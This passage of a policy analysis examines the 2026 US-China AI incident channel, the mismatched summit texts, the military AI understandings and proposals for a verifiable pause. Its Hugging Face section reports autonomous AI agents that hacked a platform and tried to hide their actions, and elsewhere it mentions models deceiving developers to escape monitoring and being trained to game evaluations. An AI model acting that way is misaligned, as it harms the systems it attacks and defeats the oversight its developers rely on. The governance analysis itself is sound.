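Exercises could help show which of these arrangements works. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend them, and Chatham House runs its own. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, players act as governments and AI companies. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported in 2024 on 43 games played over four years. International agreements came up repeatedly, and so did doubts about whether they would hold. Unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game. These findings rest on what the facilitators noticed, and players may give up a lead in a game more easily than a president would give up a real one.

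The games were not designed to compare ways of preparing. A more direct test would put current or former officials from both countries through the same crisis under different conditions. Some pairs of teams would start with a signed agreement to pause for two weeks, some with an unsigned draft, and some with nothing. The organisers would record how long each pair took to reach a deal. On the second day, they would tell one team in each pair that its company had pulled ahead, and see whether that team still agreed to stop.

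## What the United States and China had agreed by December 2026

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel, a dedicated line for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. Neither had promised to stop or slow anything. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times that year, and their governments' accounts of what they agreed differ in ways that could matter in a crisis.

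### The talks of May and September

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but no second round followed. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their written accounts of the meeting.

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. He also said that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails only because America was in the lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The leaders talked about an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

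On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, probably with Beijing's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. The AI talks were part of wider consultations on trade, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive.

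In public, Trump sounded much less interested. That week he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said that AI must always remain under human control. Roytburg (2026) concludes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy did not fully match.

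### Two texts that don't quite match

The White House published its account of the September summit as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both. Both accounts describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents.

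In the American text, the two countries "established" the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November", while in the Chinese text they agreed to establish it and would hold the next exchange "in November". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also uses the Chinese wording. These differences are probably harmless.

The choice of words for the technology could cause more trouble. The American text refers throughout to "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred name for all AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI". Either government could try to keep an accident quiet by taking "super intelligence" in its usual, stronger sense and arguing that no "SI incident" had happened, because no superintelligence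 existed yet. Washington presumably doesn't intend that reading.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, calls the one-page Chinese statement "light on details". According to the statement, the two countries will also sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), so the channel is based on two parallel announcements.

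### Alerts, testing and the Shenzhen meeting

In remarks that the Treasury released on 11 November, Bessent said the channel would carry prompt notices of serious incidents involving each country's superintelligence models. The governments also planned to share good practice on evaluating advanced models and testing them before release. But Bessent gave no start date and did not explain how either side would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. It isn't clear whether the dialogue round planned for November took place.

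Sharing testing practice could be the more useful half of this. If a treaty's trigger is a tested capability, testers in both countries must be able to examine the same model and reach the same result. Today they might not even use the same questions. But they can share only so much, because a developer who knows the exact questions can train a model to do well or badly on them.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the two holding hands and hugging briefly. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

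Trump warned that regulating AI could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi wanted the two countries to address AI's security risks together, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* reports. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the two leaders agreed on minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without going into what the word means.

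The next day Bessent announced an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in three ways in one interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved". The first version would forbid an automatic defence system from shooting down a missile by itself, while the other two would probably allow it.

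Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The 2024 promise on nuclear weapons was narrower, but Xi's government had published it. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the new understanding will work.

### Measured against a conditional commitment

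Neither September text defines an incident, sets a deadline for notice, requires anyone to act or gives either side a right to inspect. Bessent's November remarks did not fill any of these gaps.

| | North and South | The United States and China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | AI research at three times its old pace for two months | An "incident", with no definition |
| Deadline | 72 hours | Prompt notice, with no number of hours |
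| Response | Halt every training run above 10^27 FLOP for ninety days | Tell the other government |
| Verification | Resident inspectors who can read logs and meters | None |

The closest earlier agreement is the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, which also requires little more than a warning. It doesn't set a deadline in hours either; states must notify one another "forthwith". But it does define the event they must report, a release of radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another country's safety. It also lists what a notice must contain, such as the time, place and likely cause. The United States and China could adopt a similar definition and list without affecting who leads in AI.

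Giving notice of a minor incident usually does a government little harm, which is a reason to expect both governments to keep their promise to do so. More serious incidents are more damaging to disclose. If an American company lost control of a model that could break into almost any network, an honest alert would reveal to Beijing that such a model existed and that its owner could not contain it. Beijing would have the same reason to stay silent about a Chinese model. The channel may therefore go unused in the cases where it matters most.

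The AI channel is also weak because it came out of talks between a treasury secretary and a vice-premier that were mainly about tariffs. The 1972 naval rules, by contrast, were run by the two navies, which had their own reasons to keep them working. The trade truce that the two officials were managing runs only until 10 January 2027. If it collapsed, either side might suspend the AI talks too, just as Beijing cancelled the maritime consultations in 2022. But trade officials kept meeting when relations were bad, so relying on them may be safer than it seems.

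### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, acting autonomously, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents reportedly tried to hide what they had done. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, described the defence to the UN Security Council in September. According to Roytburg, Hugging Face first turned to closed American models for help, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it fought off the attack with an open model from China. At the same Security Council meeting, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared incident reporting.

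Nobody had to tell Beijing about the attack, because the channel did not exist. If it had been running in July, whether anyone had to tell Beijing would have depended on which of the American descriptions one used.

| Date | What the proposal covers | Does the attack count? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 May | Non-state actors exploiting powerful models | Probably not, since the agents were acting on their own |
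| 20 September | AI incidents that could threaten national security | Arguable |
| 25 September | "SI incidents" | Yes, if SI just means AI |
| 11 November | Serious incidents involving each country's superintelligence models | Yes, if somebody judges it serious |

Under the November wording, Washington would have been responsible for giving notice, since the agents belonged to an American company. But Washington would first have had to find out, and neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has any duties under the channel. Lim and Kok quote Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, who considers the lack of a role for private companies a key gap.

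California law might have required OpenAI to report the attack, but it allows fifteen days unless people are in imminent danger. Most of its definition of a critical incident concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. An attack on a company's servers might qualify only because the definition also covers some models that deceive their developer to escape its monitoring. The report would go to the state's emergency services office, which has no channel to the Chinese government, and no rule required anyone to tell China within the fifteen days.

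China would not have had to act on receiving it. The United States would not have had to shut down the agents, show anyone their logs or announce when the danger was over. China had some stake even though the attack targeted an American company, because Chinese developers publish many of their models on Hugging Face.

The channel would be more valuable if such a swarm broke into a Chinese company. Beijing would see hundreds of coordinated intruders coming from American servers and might take them for an American cyberattack. Suppose, using invented figures, that Beijing puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 30%. It also believes that Washington would report a real accident 90% of the time and would falsely report a deliberate attack as an accident 60% of the time. A notice from Washington would then lower Beijing's estimate only from 30% to 22%.

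If no notice came, Beijing's estimate would rise to 63%. The channel would therefore create a new danger, since Washington might be silent only because the company had not called yet. A notice backed by evidence would help far more than a bare message. If the notice had to include the agents' logs, and a deliberate attacker could produce convincing fakes only 10% of the time, Beijing's estimate would fall to about 5%. So even a channel meant purely for reassurance needs a deadline for companies to report and some way to check what they say.

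### Advice on the dialogue

The most detailed advice comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends a standing body with a narrow remit. The body would develop shared definitions of AI incidents, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Those definitions and procedures would supply much of what the September texts lack. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials and people from industry. Including them would partly answer Harjani's objection. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world.

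They model this on the maritime consultations that the United States and China began in 1998. They think those consultations show that the two countries can sustain talks if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. That reading is generous, because the consultations did little after the 2001 collision near Hainan.

A Chinese proposal is much the same. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whom Lim and Kok interviewed, wants named points of contact, a way of classifying incidents and emergency communication procedures. He argues that the two sides don't need to trust each other first, because these measures rest on shared vulnerabilities. Experts in Washington and Beijing have independently asked for nearly the same things, so agreeing on definitions is probably not the hard part.

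Getting someone to answer the phone may be harder. In 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. During the Cold War, operators in Washington and Moscow sent test messages over their hotline every hour. Regular tests of the AI channel would be easy to arrange, and a missed test would be an early sign that the channel wasn't going to work. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, similarly want the two governments to get into the habit of talking before the first AI crisis.

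The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, favours modest contacts between experts. It has held unofficial meetings on AI and national security with Tsinghua since 2019, and in October it hosted a discussion on practical steps for the dialogue, covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Experts can agree on what terms mean, but they can't make binding commitments.

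The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supports talks but does not want the United States to sign anything. There is a reasonable case for this while neither side can verify much. A signed limit might hold back American companies more than Chinese ones, because American employees and newspapers would expose a breach. But talks without a signed agreement leave everything to be negotiated during the crisis.

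China's government wants more than an incident channel. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and presented it as a way to share AI with the developing world. Xi's main requests in September included looser American controls on chips. Pakistan, a founding member of the new organisation, warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Any deal on pausing AI would probably have to address that concern, because pausing while China was behind would keep it behind.

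### Amodei's condition for a pause

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the United States to coordinate with China while staying ahead of it. His plan for slowing AI down pairs "international coordination with China on AI safety" with "holding the line on export controls". He told the Security Council on 23 September that governments should start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and then a global alert system. The United States and China instead began with alerts, which require the least of them.

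Export controls may both help and hinder such a deal. Bessent and Amodei both see America's lead as a source of safety, and Bessent thinks it brought China into talks. But the controls are meant to preserve that lead, and in the model of A and B, a larger expected lead for A makes A's promises harder for B to believe. George Chen, a consultant quoted by Lim and Kok, says that China regards America's "zero sum" attitude as the main problem.

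On 6 December Amodei wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor the American AI industry should pause alone, but that they should join a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China". He thought the chances of such a pause, especially a lasting one, were "very low", but added that "we should try". International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes the post at length.

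Only a week earlier he had called a pause infeasible and undesirable. The change is smaller than it sounds, because he had thought a pause undesirable partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and a pause that bound China would address that concern. He still doubts that a pause is feasible, for much the same reason that Fearon and Powell would give, which is that it is easier for states to agree to stop than to keep to the agreement.

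He thinks a global slowdown is more realistic. Democracies would regulate their own companies. Export controls, action against distillation and better security at laboratories would slow China enough to make that regulation feasible, and China would slow itself somewhat because the Communist Party sees AI as a political threat. Negotiation would add a few measures, such as incident hotlines and a ban on the most horrific military uses.

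Reports differ on what Amodei thinks could give safety researchers at least an extra year or two. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), a Reuters story, says a global pause could. 林 (2026), in *不單方暫停AI 阿莫代：除非中國也停*, credits the package of slowing measures instead. The second version fits his argument better, because the package is what he thinks might actually happen.

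Hardly any of that package depends on a promise between the two governments, so the commitment problem barely arises. It also gives them no provision to invoke if AI research suddenly speeds up and the controls prove too weak. His condition for a pause could fill that gap if it became law. Congress could order American companies to pause whenever China verifiably did, and China could adopt a corresponding law, like the matching laws that North and South might have passed. Both laws would need inspectors or chip records to verify a pause, and the two governments had announced no work on either before Trump and Xi's next meeting, due in Miami in mid-December.
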